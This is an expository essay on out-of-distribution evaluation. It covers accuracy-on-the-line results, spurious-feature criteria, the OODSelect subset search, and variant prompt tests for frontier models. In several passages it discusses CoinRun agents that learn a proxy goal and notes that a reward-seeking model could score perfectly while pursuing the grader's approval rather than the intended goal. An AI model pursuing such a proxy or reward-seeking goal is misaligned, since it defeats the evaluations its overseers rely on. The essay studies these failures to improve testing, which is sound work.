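$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

where ID stands for familiar (in-distribution) data and OOD for shifted data. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where accuracies bunch up. With $a = 2$ and no error, a model with 84 percent on familiar data gets 69 percent on shifted data, and a model with 98 percent gets 85. Improving the first score reliably improves the second.

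*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several domains. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best results on all seven datasets, although other methods were designed specifically for shifted data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks on which accuracy on familiar and shifted data rises together don't test for reliance on spurious correlations, so these results don't show that such correlations rarely matter in practice. A model that exploits a spurious feature gains accuracy on familiar data. If the shift made that feature misleading, the model would lose accuracy on shifted data, and the two scores would no longer rise together. Where they do rise together, the feature is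 still useful after the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features and show that the two scores stop rising together when these conditions hold. They then audited leading datasets and found that the scores still rise together on most of them.

An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states a criterion in words: after the shift, the spurious correlation must either reverse or become weak enough relative to noise. An example from Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes it possible to work out how weak. They generate data by

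$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ causes $y$, the features in $\mathbf{r}$ do not, and $s$ sets how $\mathbf{r}$ relates to $y$. In training $s$ is 1. They compare a model that uses all the features with one that uses only $x$. Suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent, and that $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. With plenty of training data, the first model's expected squared error is $(1-s)^2 + 1$ and the second's is $s^2 + 1$:

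| $s$ in the test | Error using all features | Error using only $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The correlation has to lose half its strength before relying on it becomes a disadvantage. Machlanski and colleagues ran the first and last cases and found the same order. At $s = 0.75$, a measurable shift, the model with the shortcut would still rank first on a benchmark. A tester who moves the cheese by only two squares has the same problem.

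A fair objection is that a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still be a reliable guide to it, as symptoms are to an illness, and a model that uses it isn't making a mistake. Nastl and Hardt showed in 2024 that models using every available feature consistently beat models restricted to causal ones on real datasets, including one about income and one about voting. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the datasets with the largest differences and found that many of the supposedly causal features had shifted the most, while many of the others had hardly shifted. This explains the result but doesn't overturn it, because the non-causal features were still worth using in those datasets.

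So a rising line shows only that the shortcuts did no net harm in that test. Whether they would do harm elsewhere depends on where people use the model. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a system that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Looking for the tube will raise the system's score on a test set where treated patients still have tubes, but the patients who most need the system don't have one yet.

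Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation. Shah and colleagues imagined a social assistant that had learned to book restaurants before COVID-19, and the pandemic would have tested it in this way.

The criterion has a weakness when applied to agents. Suppose that several CoinRun agents all run to the end of the level and differ only in how often they survive. In levels with a moved coin, each collects 30 percent of the coins it lives long enough to pass:

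| Agent | Coins collected, usual place | Coins collected, moved |
|---|---|---|
| Survives half the time | 50% | 15% |
| Survives 70 percent of the time | 70% | 21% |
| Survives 90 percent of the time | 90% | 27% |

The two scores are perfectly correlated, even though the test separates the goals and every agent has the proxy goal. An agent that goes for the coin and survives 70 percent of the time would score about 70 on both and would not fit this pattern. A comparison therefore needs models that differ in what they rely on, not just in skill. In classifier research, Teney and colleagues found in 2023 that some real datasets showed other patterns, including weak and negative correlations, when they compared a more diverse selection of models.

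### What an average over shifted data hides

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on a shifted dataset overall, yet do worse on many of its examples. Suppose one model has 80 percent accuracy on familiar data and a second has 90 percent. On three quarters of the shifted data, the first model has 72 percent accuracy and the second has 70. On the remaining quarter, the first has 40 percent and the second has 80. The second model's average is higher, at 72.5 percent compared with 64, even though it does worse on most of the shifted data.

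Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on familiar test data.
2. Record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy on familiar data.
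4. Confirm the result with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

| Task | Shifted examples | Size of subset | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1,800 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 710 |
| Tumours, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 944 |
| Animals in wildlife-camera images | 6,122 | 1,500 | 2,980 |
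| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 2,804 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all shifted examples and −0.60 in the subset, which contains 77 percent of those examples. In randomly chosen subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. Among the examples that models most often got wrong, it was close to zero rather than negative, which means that the method was not just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. The reversal also held when the search used one family of network architectures and the check used another, though its strength changed.

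Spurious features are a likely explanation but not the only one. If the hospital in the test set judged borderline images by a different convention, the models that had best learned the training hospitals' convention would do worst on those images, even if they used no irrelevant features. Salaudeen and colleagues show that the share of images labelled as having no finding was nearly the same in the subset as in the full set. That makes a broad difference in labelling less likely, but differences that cancel out would not change the share.

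OODSelect also doesn't identify the feature responsible. When the researchers had AI models caption the images and propose descriptions of the selected subsets, the results were inconsistent. Someone still has to study the examples, guess the feature and build an edit to test that guess, much as a tester does after an automatic search for high-regret levels. The method also needs up to 4,200 trained models per dataset. For an agent that takes 30 GPU hours to train, that would be about 126,000 GPU hours.

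### Measuring a drop or a direction

An ordinary robustness test measures how far performance falls under a broad shift, while a held-out scenario uses a chosen shift to show the direction in which behaviour changes. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) explains why evaluation needs both. A change of domain lowers the performance of almost any model, so a drop does not show that the model learned the wrong features. A shortcut causes a selective failure, and diagnosing it requires changing the suspected feature while preserving the relevant one.

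Imagine two CoinRun agents that each collect 98 percent of coins in ordinary levels. The first runs to the end of the level. The second goes for the coin, but it trained on few background designs and easily loses sight of enemies. A broad test has 1,000 episodes of three types:

| Type of level | Episodes | Coins, first agent | Coins, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 600 | 570 | 420 |
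| More enemies | 300 | 270 | 240 |
| Moved coin | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 740 (74%) |

The first agent loses 11 points and the second loses 24, so the agent with the proxy goal appears more robust. Separating the three types of level helps, because the first agent's failures cluster in the levels where the coin has moved. The agents' routes in those levels then show why each one failed. If the first agent ran past the coin to the end in 66 of its 70 failures, and the second died on its way to the coin in all 20 of its failures, the first has a wrong goal and the second has lost skill.

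An agent's behavior gives more evidence about why it failed than a classifier's label does. A classifier with two labels can get a given image wrong in only one way. If it labels a landbird as a waterbird, the background may have misled it, or the image may simply have been blurred. An agent that misses the coin can get stuck, die, wander or run competently to a particular place. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that it is difficult to distinguish lost capability from a wrong goal in supervised learning.

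Broad tests are still useful because, unlike chosen shifts, they don't require anyone to suspect the background, the wall or the coin's position in advance. A test suite can include many kinds of change, and an unexpected cluster of failures can be the first hint of a proxy. But a given suite may not contain the right changes. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about question-answering systems in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They compare scores on out-of-distribution datasets with specific failures that earlier research had documented in such systems, rather than assuming that the datasets capture those failures.

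### Variant tests for frontier models

It is often unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for today's largest models. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that datasets gathered from the web cover so many domains that they may include the test domains. Salaudeen and colleagues faced this problem in their aggregation study when they tested models that handle both images and text. Accuracy on the data treated as in-distribution was always positively correlated with accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness because the models were not trained specifically on either set. Both sets may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their web training data.

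One response is to write new questions and vary them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. Each original prompt has three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, these change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the prompts, which should slow their spread into training data.

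The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent (range 80.5 to 92.4). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the fall from 97 to 86 percent would occur without any shortcut. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Each original prompt also had to make at least one of five screening models fail at least once in four tries, with an error that looked absurd for such a capable system. Because the prompts were selected this way rather than sampled at random from easy questions, the scores don't estimate how often these models fail on simple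 requests in everyday use.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This suggests that most of the failures were failures of capability. A model that misjudges which mugs are steaming needs better vision, and nothing in the result indicates that it was pursuing a goal other than the right answer.

Variant tests could reveal more about shortcuts if testers recorded which wrong answer a model gives. Suppose the question asks how many mugs in front are not steaming, and the picture shows seven mugs in front, four of them without steam. A model that ignores the word "not" would answer 3, and one that ignores the steam would answer 7. If a model's errors across a family of variants keep matching one of these rules as the numbers change, the model probably follows that rule. If the errors scatter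 around the right answer, it probably miscounts.

Even then, the result would concern a shortcut in how the model reads or sees, which may not be a goal. Rewording a question about mugs also doesn't separate the intended goal from the goal of getting the grader's approval, because a reward-seeking model would also try to count the mugs correctly in every version. Even a perfect score would not show which goal a model had.
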